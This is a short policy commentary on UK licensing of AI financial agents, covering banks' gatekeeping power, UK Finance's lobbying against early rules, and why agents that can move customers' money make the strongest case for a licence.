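A start-up can sometimes avoid needing its own licence by supplying its technology to a licensed firm. Buckingham Capital Consulting notes that this becomes harder if the start-up deals directly with customers and its agent controls their payments. The arrangement also gives banks power over potential competitors. That matters because the FCA expects agents to influence which products customers compare, according to Insurance News' *AI agents to be ‘powerful gatekeepers’*. If only a few large companies can afford to offer licensed agents, they will have most of that influence.

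UK Finance (2025), which represents banks, argued against introducing rules for agents too early and wanted any new expectations to address specific points of uncertainty. This advice warrants some caution because it would spare the group's members new costs. They already have licences, so they would also benefit from strict enforcement of the existing licensing requirement against newcomers.

The case for requiring a licence is strongest when an agent can move a customer's money, because one error or fraud can empty an account before anyone notices. An agent that only compares savings accounts can still give bad advice, but the customer has time to decide against following it. The FCA's AI Lab, which helps firms test agentic products, could let a start-up try an agent with a small number of customers and low payment limits before it pays for full authorisation.
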